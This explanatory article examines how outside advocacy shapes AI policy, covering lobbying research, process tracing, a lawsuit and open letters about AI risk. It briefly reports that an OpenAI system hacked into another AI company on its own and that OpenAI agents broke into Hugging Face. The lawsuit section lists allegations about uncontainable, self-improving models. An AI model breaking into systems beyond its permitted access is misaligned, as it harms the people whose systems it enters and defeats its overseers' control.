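# Which advocacy activities change AI policy: open letters compared with campaigns, elections, bills, institutions and research

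## How is AI policy made, and where can outsiders influence it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, executive orders, budgets, agency rules and court orders that governments use to promote or restrain the building and use of AI systems. Much of the dispute since 2023 concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which a handful of companies build. Officials decide AI policy, and advocacy is organised effort by people outside government to influence their decisions. Many people advocate on AI policy, including company lobbyists, consumer groups, academics, wealthy donors and charities worried about catastrophic accidents.

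A campaign can produce many outputs, such as signatures, meetings and advertisements, without changing policy. A policy change is a binding or operative act of government, such as a law, order, budget or new agency, or the blocking of such an act. Several steps lie between a campaign's outputs and a policy change, and different people control each step.

### From a problem to an enforced rule

Policymaking starts when presidents, ministers, committee chairs and their staff choose which problems to take up, since they face far more than they have time for. Outsiders can supply evidence that a problem exists, a way of describing it, and some sign that voters or respected experts care.

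In the US Congress, a member's staff then write the text of a bill, with help from the legislature's own lawyers. In the United Kingdom, government lawyers draft bills on instructions from ministers' departments. Few of these people know much about how AI models work, so outsiders who do can supply definitions, thresholds and sometimes whole clauses. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts. In discussing remedies, the paper identifies the period before anyone has drafted a proposal as potentially the most important for outside access. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies hold much of the expertise lawmakers seek, and have a stake in what lawmakers decide.

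Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed in 2006 that lobbying works mainly as a "legislative subsidy", meaning free labour and information for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Older accounts held that lobbyists trade campaign money for votes or persuade undecided legislators. In *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, an essay on AI lobbying from before the 2026 midterm elections, cainhillier prefers the subsidy account because lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies and little on undecided legislators. cainhillier also claims that legislators adopt lobbyists' material without checking it, which the subsidy account does not require.

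A finished draft still needs a sponsor with power over the agenda. In Congress, a committee chair can hold hearings on a bill and put it to a vote, or ignore it, and most bills never leave committee. In Britain, a minister usually makes the comparable choice, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the timetable. Outsiders can suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing, propose amendments, and ask constituents to call their legislators.

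Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. At this stage, advocates supply vote counts and endorsements, and raise the prospect of helping or opposing legislators at the next election. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. State governors have similar powers, so advocates working on a state bill may end up trying to persuade one person. In Britain, the monarch's assent to a bill is a formality that comes after the real decisions have been made.

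A signed law may do little on its own, because agencies often have to write the detailed rules. In the United States, they generally do this through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, and replies to them when it issues the final version. Outsiders can file comments, run technical tests or report violations. They can also try to influence the agency's budget, since an agency without money or skilled staff cannot enforce much.

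Supporters of a new law have to win at each of these steps, while opponents can stop it at any of them. In figures that cainhillier cites from the political scientist Christine Mahoney, 81% of US advocates defending the status quo reported at least some success, against 41% of those seeking change. Lobbyists reported getting everything they wanted 60% of the time on niche issues and 7% of the time on system-wide ones. The figure was 40% on issues with no press coverage and zero on those with more than 50 news stories. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because lobbyists were reporting their own success and the press figures come from only 65 cases. But the overall pattern is plausible, and it is discouraging for anyone with ambitious plans for AI, because AI is a broad subject that newspapers cover constantly and organised camps dispute.

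The side that benefits from the status quo can also change. Advocates who want a new federal safety law are asking for change, but once states have passed their own laws, the same advocates are defending those laws against anyone who wants Congress to override them.

### The places of decision

Congress can make national rules and override state laws on the same subject, a power called preemption. The Associated Press reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) that Congress had not regulated AI by November 2026. That inaction made the other venues more important.

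The White House can move much faster than Congress. A president can issue an executive order in a day, direct agencies, choose their heads and press companies to make voluntary commitments. But an order mostly binds the government and cannot create powers that Congress never granted, and the next president can cancel it. Outsiders who want such an order need access to a small group of advisers rather than the support of a majority of legislators.

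State legislatures and governors can set rules for companies that do business in their states, and the largest AI developers do business in nearly every state. California matters more than most because many of those developers have their headquarters there. Local voters decide some questions directly through ballot measures, including whether to allow a data centre nearby.

In the United Kingdom, ministers can fund a research body, issue guidance to regulators or make detailed rules under powers Parliament has already granted, all without a new Act of Parliament. Members of Parliament and peers can question ministers, hold inquiries and amend bills, but they rarely pass a law that the government opposes. A British campaign that persuades a hundred backbenchers may therefore still fail to change the law.

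### Why timing matters

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how US federal officials come to take up some issues and neglect others, and found the process less orderly than the stages suggest. He described three separate "streams" running through government. The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to believe need action. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists develop and refine whether or not anyone currently wants them. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and the balance of power among parties and interest groups.

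Policy changes when the three streams come together: officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is available, and the political climate allows action. Kingdon called this moment a policy window and stressed that it closes quickly. The people who bring the streams together are "policy entrepreneurs", who put their own time, money or reputation into a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem. That chance often comes from a focusing event, a sudden incident that puts a problem on the political agenda.

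Two events in the second half of 2026 illustrate this. In July an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. In November the Democrats won back control of Congress while stressing the need to regulate AI, and the Associated Press thought this might end Congress's inaction. The hack belongs to the problem stream and the election to the politics stream. No advocacy group caused the hack, but a group could prepare beforehand by having a draft law ready and a legislator willing to introduce it.

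On this model, work that seems to achieve nothing may matter later, because a proposal can sit unused for years and then become law within weeks. A campaign with excellent arguments can also fail because it came in the wrong year. The model has weaknesses, however. It is much better at describing past windows than at predicting new ones, and Kingdon built it to explain what gets onto the agenda of one national government. Later scholars stretched it to cover other countries and the later stages of policymaking. Any method for judging influence also has to deal with the problem that whoever is active when a window opens will look effective.

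### Six activities and the legal forms behind them

Advocates can work privately with officials (insider advocacy) or put public pressure on them (outsider advocacy), and most large organisations do some of both. In the United States, an organisation's legal form limits what it may do.

A charity, which US tax law calls a 501(c)(3), can offer its donors a tax deduction. In return, it may do only limited lobbying for or against particular legislation, and it may not support or oppose candidates. It may freely publish research and educate officials. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit whose donors get no deduction. It may lobby without limit, do some election work so long as this is not its main purpose, and keep its donors private. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.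 It must disclose its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), the people who funded that 501(c)(4) may never be named. Many causes have two or three of these bodies working side by side.

| Activity | What it consists of | Where it mainly acts | US legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | A public statement with named signatories, addressed to governments, companies or the public | Attention | Any, though a charity must count a call to pass a particular bill as lobbying |
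| Sustained campaign aimed at legislators | Briefings, meetings and calls from constituents, repeated over months or years | Attention, sponsorship, votes | 501(c)(4) without limit; a charity may brief freely but lobby only within its limit |
| Campaign on a bill | Drafting, amendments, witnesses, coalitions and pressure for or against one text | Drafting to signature | Mostly 501(c)(4) |
| Election spending | Advertising and organising to elect or defeat candidates | Who holds office when later votes come | Super PAC; 501(c)(4) in part; never a charity |
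| Institution-building | Founding expert bodies in or near government, and placing skilled people in them | Drafting and enforcement | Often a charity |
| Policy research | Studies, tests and model rules that officials can use | Drafting and enforcement | Often a charity |

These activities overlap. A researcher may testify for a bill, and an open letter may start a campaign that lasts for years. The activities also differ in how directly they affect a decision. Signing a letter is several steps removed from making a law, while an adviser inside a ministry may be writing the relevant paragraph.

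### The courts as a further route

Outsiders can sue without an official taking up their cause. A judge must respond to a properly filed complaint, even if only to dismiss it, and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) binds the defendant as firmly as a statute. But plaintiffs must usually show that the defendant is breaking an existing law and that they themselves have been harmed by it.

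The most ambitious attempt so far began on 12 November 2026, when four non-profits announced a suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (*Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into such systems.

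The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence, which would far surpass them;
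- releasing advanced models that could bring about a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that the companies may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Private parties can sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property, which probably explains why the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

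The plaintiffs rely on the defendants' own words as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for a sale of shares, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they do less to show that anyone has broken the law. The allegations about hacking concern events that have already happened, but on superintelligence the plaintiffs are asking a judge to prevent a future harm. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, whose headline gave the attorneys' answer as "Not So Fast", lawyers had already raised doubts about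 whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens.

Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled in the case and no defendant had filed a response. The suit so far counts as an advocacy output rather than an outcome.

State officials have used the same route with more legal power. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported on 28 September that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, the motion was still pending in mid-November, and OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume without further safeguards. The filing may have caused the pause before any judge ruled, but OpenAI was also dealing with the hacking incidents at the time. Even if the filing did cause it, a company's own decision to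 pause is not a policy change.

### Companies on the same routes

AI companies and their trade associations lobby, draft text, fund research, spend on elections and go to court, as other advocates do, but usually with more money. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Their paper is about regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good laws that companies persuaded legislators to pass and bad laws that industry had no part in.

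Wei and colleagues sort industry influence into 15 mechanisms in five groups:

- Personal engagement covers ordinary lobbying and procedural obstruction, such as serial lawsuits to stop an agency enforcing a rule.
- Incentive shaping covers donations and gifts, private threats, and the "revolving door" through which people move between government and industry jobs.
- Information capture covers setting the agenda, withholding or selecting information, and flooding officials with more of it than they can assess.
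- Cultural capture works through officials' sense of shared identity with industry, their social networks and their deference to high status.
- Indirect capture runs through academics, the media, public relations, and private bodies such as auditors and standards-setters.

Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important mechanism in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine. Donations came up in only four, but the interviews took place in January and February 2024, well before the super PAC spending of the 2026 elections. One interviewee gave an example of the revolving door: a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't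 establish whether the second seat changed any policy. The interview counts don't measure effects on policy either, because they record what experts noticed and worried about.

The interviewees mostly feared that industry would get weak rules or none, rather than the strict rules that incumbents in other industries have sometimes sought to keep out competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Few of the 15 mechanisms can be used only by companies. A foundation that wants stricter rules can also pay for a professor's laboratory, place a technical adviser in a legislator's office or run an advertising campaign.

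## How can we tell whether advocacy caused a policy change?

When a company or a charity takes credit for a law, it is making a claim about what would have happened without its work. Nobody can observe that, because a legislature votes on a bill once, while every interested group is trying to influence the result.

Lobbying is concentrated on a few issues. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech counted the groups working on each of 137 issues drawn from the disclosure reports that US lobbyists must file. The median issue involved 15 groups, but eight issues involved more than 300, and the busiest 5% accounted for over 45% of all the lobbying. The best-known federal AI bills are presumably among the more crowded issues, where it is hardest to tell what any one group added.

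Advocacy groups also tend to work on the policies that already look likely to change, so a high success rate may only show that a group is good at picking them. Selection can also make advocacy look less effective than it is. A trade association may spend the most when it is close to losing, and its spending will then look useless even if it improved the group's chances.

Advocacy also prompts opponents to mobilize. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes the fight in 2000 over permanent normal trade relations with China. The Democrats' whole vote-counting operation in the House of Representatives worked against the bill and lost, because the White House, three former presidents, much of business and the Republican leadership supported it. Neither side would have drawn in so many powerful allies if the other had stayed small, so we can learn little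 from the final vote about what either campaign achieved.

Policy changes can also come long after the advocacy that contributed to them. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, 2011) traces the 2010 US health care law to decades of effort, including a conspicuous failure in the early 1990s. An evaluation in 1995 would have judged that effort unsuccessful.

Random assignment avoids several of these difficulties, and researchers have run field experiments on contacting legislators and on election spending. But nobody can randomly assign a long campaign for a national law, so evidence about such campaigns has to come from comparing many of them or studying one closely.

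### A random sample of lobbying

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to know what usually happens in lobbying, whereas most accounts start from a famous victory or a scandal. They needed a random sample of issues, but no list of issues existed. Instead, they sampled organisations from the 1996 disclosure reports of 5,907 organisations, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the number of issues it had listed. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each selected organisation to describe the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on, and politely steered people back when they wanted to discuss a more interesting one.

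A busy organisation was more likely to enter the sample, but any one of its issues was less likely to be chosen, and the two effects cancel out. An issue's chance of selection therefore depended on how many organisations were working on it. This method produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the sale of bear organs. The researchers interviewed 315 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. However, 75 of the 173 people they first approached did not take part, and the method probably missed lawsuits and disputes that only an agency handled.

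After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it was still unchanged on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. So most campaigns for change failed, but those that succeeded usually won significant changes.

To test the effect of money, Baumgartner and colleagues grouped the advocates on each issue into sides that wanted the same outcome, whether or not their members worked together. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where a comparison was possible, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Across eight measures of resources, including membership and allies in government, the side with more won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. They estimate that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful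 efforts.

This is partly because rich and poor groups often join the same side, where they win or lose together. Well-funded sides also tend to attract well-funded opponents, so a large imbalance existed on only 19 of the 98 issues.

cainhillier's essay on AI lobbying cites the book as clear evidence that spending has no meaningful relationship with success. That goes too far. When Baumgartner and colleagues measured each side's resources against its opponents' and held other factors constant, money did matter. Moving from a poor position to a strong one (from the 20th to the 80th percentile) raised defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy for two years from 76% to 94%. For challengers, the same move raised the chance of winning some change from 17% to 32%. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and had vanished for challengers.

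The 19 lopsided issues support the same conclusion, though less strongly than the book suggests. Defenders won six of the seven issues where they had a large advantage, while challengers won five of the 12 where they did, which is about how often policy changed in the whole sample.

The president's position made a much bigger difference than money. With other factors at typical values, defenders had an 88% chance of keeping the existing policy for two years, but a 29% chance if the administration was pushing for change. Challengers' chances fell from 24% to 6% if the administration opposed them. In one case, AIDS activists and human rights groups wanted to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. The drug companies had more resources, and Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive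 order. The activists got what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they influenced the decision, since Clinton may have needed little persuading.

The interviews behind these findings ended in 2002, eight years before super PACs existed, and they cover lobbying much better than elections. The findings are also correlations. If groups spend most on their hardest fights, money could have a real effect and still show almost no relationship with winning.

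### The advantage of the existing policy

Defending the policy already in place was one of the best predictors of success in the study. Part of the reason is that defenders have several points at which to stop a bill, but Baumgartner and colleagues found others. The most common obstacle was indifference, which helps defenders. Over 40% of the sides complained that they could not get anyone's attention. The officials who control the agenda often helped to write the existing policy and are slow to believe that it has failed. Defenders can also do much to protect a policy by raising doubts about the cost and side effects of changing it, while challengers have to show that their proposal would work.

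Each issue also has a community of specialists who already know the arguments and can quickly point out what a new proposal leaves out. On 22 of the 98 issues, two or more sides wanted change but worked against one another, while defenders of existing policy nearly always formed a single side.

A group that takes credit for killing a bill may have done very little, because most bills die anyway. This applies both to an AI company celebrating the failure of a safety bill and to a safety group celebrating the failure of an industry one. Because fewer bills pass, a bill's passage is better evidence that somebody's advocacy worked, although it may not have been the advocacy of the group claiming credit.

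The study may miss the influence of money if wealthy interests won their battles decades ago, because the law would already favour them and they would only need to keep it as it is. Baumgartner and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using student loans as their example. At the time of the study, banks lent to students and the federal government guaranteed repayment, so the banks earned fees with no risk. Banks that successfully defended this arrangement would look like ordinary winners in a dispute, even though the arrangement came from their earlier influence.

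In their reply, they accept most of this. They agree that existing policy reflects past inequalities, and that the privileged benefit when it survives. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, his university's research magazine, "It's not that money doesn't matter." But they argue that if a policy already reflects the balance of power between the groups, there is no particular reason to expect the next change to favour the rich again.

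The reply is sound, but it narrows the finding. The study measures who wins disputes that have already begun, but it can't measure who made the rules or which disputes never started. Its sample included almost no issues concerning the needs of poor Americans. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded from the book that money at least guarantees a chance to take part.

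The objection is weaker for AI, at least so far. AI is a new technology, so it began without a federal law, and no company had to lobby for that at first. Companies may since have helped to prevent such a law, and the rules they help to write now will be the existing policy in later disputes.

### Judging organisations instead of campaigns

Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can reliably evaluate a single campaign. They compare the campaign for health care reform with the one for a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited US carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Both had years of preparation, plenty of money, broad coalitions and support from parts of business. Health reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, the health campaign's success gives a foundation little reason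 to copy its tactics.

Tactics also become less effective over time. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support, but it became nearly useless when everybody did it. Lawsuits by public interest groups were very effective in the 1970s, but less so once their targets had built their own legal organisations. A list of best practices would therefore go out of date as opponents learned from it.

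Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge the advocates. A good organisation notices changes in the political climate, drops methods that have stopped working, and has the trust of the people who matter on its issue. An evaluator can observe these qualities over many years and several campaigns, during which good and bad luck should partly even out. Teles and Schmitt compare evaluation to the work of an intelligence analyst, who combines sources that are each unreliable in a different way. They also want funders to assess all their grants together over a long period, and to tolerate many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

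This is sensible advice for a foundation, but reputation is an unreliable guide to influence. Teles and Schmitt admit that advocates judge rivals too harshly and friends too kindly, and that all of them have reason to exaggerate their own importance. Baumgartner and colleagues tested one reputational measure, *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies in Washington. Having more of these lobbies on a side had almost no correlation with success after four years (−0.02), partly because they often opposed one another. Teles and Schmitt could also answer that they mean an organisation's standing among specialists on its own issue, which a national list measures poorly.

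Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a more structured method, which scores a project on nine conditions, from effective champions to favourable timing. The method may help a funder choose between campaigns in advance, but it is less useful for assigning credit afterwards, because a campaign with powerful champions and good timing might have won without the funder's money.

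Neither approach can establish whether a particular letter, briefing or research paper changed a particular law. That requires examining the individual case.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single outcome. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. Suppose a think tank claims that its brief shaped a clause in an AI bill. If that is true, somebody involved in the drafting must have encountered the brief or its ideas before the clause took its final form. If a company lobbyist supplied the clause instead, an earlier company document may contain the same text.

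Researchers sort such evidence by how much it proves, using four tests that the political scientist Keith Dowding traces to a 1997 work by Stephen Van Evera. One is the hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive, though passing does not prove it. Another is the smoking gun test. Andrew Bennett explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that passing this test comes close to proving a claim, though failing it does not refute the claim. The examples below are invented.

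| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example for the think tank's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | The think tank met the bill's sponsor that year |
| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim is almost certainly false | The drafters had access to the brief's ideas before they wrote the clause |
| Smoking gun | Strong support | Some doubt | A drafter's email asks to copy the brief's wording |
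| Doubly decisive | Strong support, and rival explanations fail | The claim is almost certainly false | A complete drafting record names the brief as the only source |

According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Most cases rest on weaker clues, which evaluators can weigh using Bayes' rule. They start with how likely the claim seemed beforehand, then adjust for how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

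All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before looking at the text, an evaluator gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the brief shaped the clause. The evaluator then finds that the clause closely matches the brief's wording. If the brief did shape the clause, the chance of such a match might be 0.5, since drafters often take an idea and rewrite it. If the brief played no part, the chance might be 0.05, because both texts could have borrowed from an older law. The updated probability is:

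(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.71

The match was ten times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, so finding it raised the evaluator's belief in the claim from 0.2 to about 0.71. Finding no match would have lowered that belief only to about 0.12.

The answer depends heavily on the last of the three inputs, the chance of a coincidental match. If the matching phrase is standard legal language, that chance might be 0.25, and the same discovery would raise belief only to 0.33. An evaluator who reads the brief and the bill but never checks older laws could easily miss that the phrase is standard. The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who began at 0.05 would end at about 0.34. Writing the numbers down lets critics see which one they dispute, though it doesn't make the numbers accurate.

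In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) applied a version of this method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. They argue that explicit rules for collecting and weighing evidence reduce confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a favoured explanation. This bias is a danger when advocates pay for evaluations of their own work.

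According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. In the example, 0.71 is the probability that the brief shaped the clause. Even if it did, officials might have written an equally good clause without it, or the clause might not change what any company does.

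### Four questions to ask of any claimed success

1. Did policy change? Outputs alone do not count, and blocking a law counts only if the law had a real chance of passing.

2. Was the activity necessary? It was if the change would not have come at about the same time, and in about the same form, without it. The answer is usually a matter of probability. Sometimes several groups were each strong enough to win alone, so that no single one was necessary even though the advocacy as a whole was.

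3. How strong was the result? Among the cases that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, health professionals wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for infants. In 1999 Congress gave them 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each. Policy had changed, but by much less than they had asked for.

4. Did it last? After years of pressure from labour unions, the Clinton administration issued broad rules in late 2000 to protect workers from physical strain. The next Congress revoked them before they took effect. Teles and Schmitt give a slower example, the 1986 reform of US income tax, which later changes undid bit by bit. Airline deregulation, by contrast, survived strong early opposition.

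## What have open letters about AI achieved?

An open letter doesn't oblige anyone to act, so it can change policy only by changing what people believe, especially about each other's views. Researchers who think AI could cause human extinction may each keep quiet for fear of ridicule. When several hundred of them sign the same sentence, each learns that the others agree and that everyone else now knows this too, which game theorists call common knowledge. This makes the view safer to state, and it lets an official with no technical training point to a list of experts instead of defending a personal hunch.

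The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in a note accompanying its *Statement on AI Risk* that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute, another US non-profit, included almost the same note with its *Statement on Superintelligence* two years later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave creating common knowledge as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

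Letters also get press coverage, since a list of famous names makes an easy news story, and they give later campaigners a text to quote. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), UNESCO used the institute's pause letter within days of its publication to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics.

### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. Their other proposals included new regulators, tracking of powerful AI systems and large stocks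 of computing power, watermarks on AI output, outside audits and liability for harm.

Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported 1,125 signatories at publication, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total on the institute's website later reached 31,810. The institute admitted that someone had shared the letter before its release and that pranksters had added false names, which it had to remove.

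No company paused. A year later, the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024).

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read it all. The respondents all thought AI development was moving too fast, but most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. Many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, another signatory, thought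 the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

The sample is small, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. The interviews also took place when it was already fairly clear that nobody was going to pause, so it would have been natural for interviewees to say they had never expected a pause. Still, the study gives reason not to treat a signature count as a measure of support for a letter's request. Tens of thousands of signatures showed widespread unease about AI, but they were much weaker evidence of support for a pause.

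On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it made no request, people who would never have endorsed a pause could sign it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. One was Ted Lieu, a sitting congressman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and that staff had checked each signature by email or personal contact.

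The pause letter failed by its own standard, because the pause it called for did not happen. The extinction statement made no such specific request, so it is harder to evaluate.

### A prohibition, a brake and a reply

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned with a stronger request, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Politicians of either party could find someone on the list whom their own voters trust.

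The Future of Life Institute counted about 15,000 names on the statement on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 by November. The statement's website has shown 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main website has shown 134,015. Congress did not enact the prohibition in the following year.

Some of the coalition's breadth may depend on ambiguity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although it calls for a "prohibition" and Semafor covered it under the headline *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). A US poll that the institute released the same day found that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's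 president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the nearest figure in the poll is the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, and the other 95% could include people with no view on superintelligence.

Employees of the frontier companies made the next major request, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* they asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems carry out AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and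 Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) made clear that the employees wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. But ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development, so many readers will have misunderstood the request. When organisers seek press coverage, headline writers will restate their request.

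Careful wording helped attract the signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that "pacing" avoids the history of words like "pause" and "shutdown", and that people could sign without holding any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the result "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes it could create.

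It is unclear how much the letter added. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* covered a similar proposal from OpenAI days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed pacing with White House officials and that his company's researchers had helped to shape the letter. So officials already knew where the leaders of two companies stood. They could learn from the letter that many senior technical staff agreed, including at Google and Meta.

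By September, the signatories of a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website were asking frontier companies for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The word "pacing" had spread, though Altman and Anthropic were using it before the employees' letter. The White House also moved towards overseeing frontier AI that year, but it had several other reasons.

Four days before the employees' letter, another group published an opposing letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It had 25 organisations as signatories at launch, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August. They wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation,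 which means training one model on another's outputs.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets this letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions. That was a reasonable worry, because export controls had just forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position, asking for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and denying that it had ever wanted a ban on open weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* lists five such documents from industry between 14 and 28 July, including proposals from the heads of Google DeepMind and Meta.

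OpenAI backed both letters, although their texts are in tension, if not quite contradictory. The open-weights signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Such models would be the hardest for a government to deal with if it wanted to pace AI development. An official who received both letters in one week would have learned that the industry was divided and that some companies were on both sides. The powerful Washington lobbies that Baumgartner and colleagues studied often cancelled one another out in a similar way.

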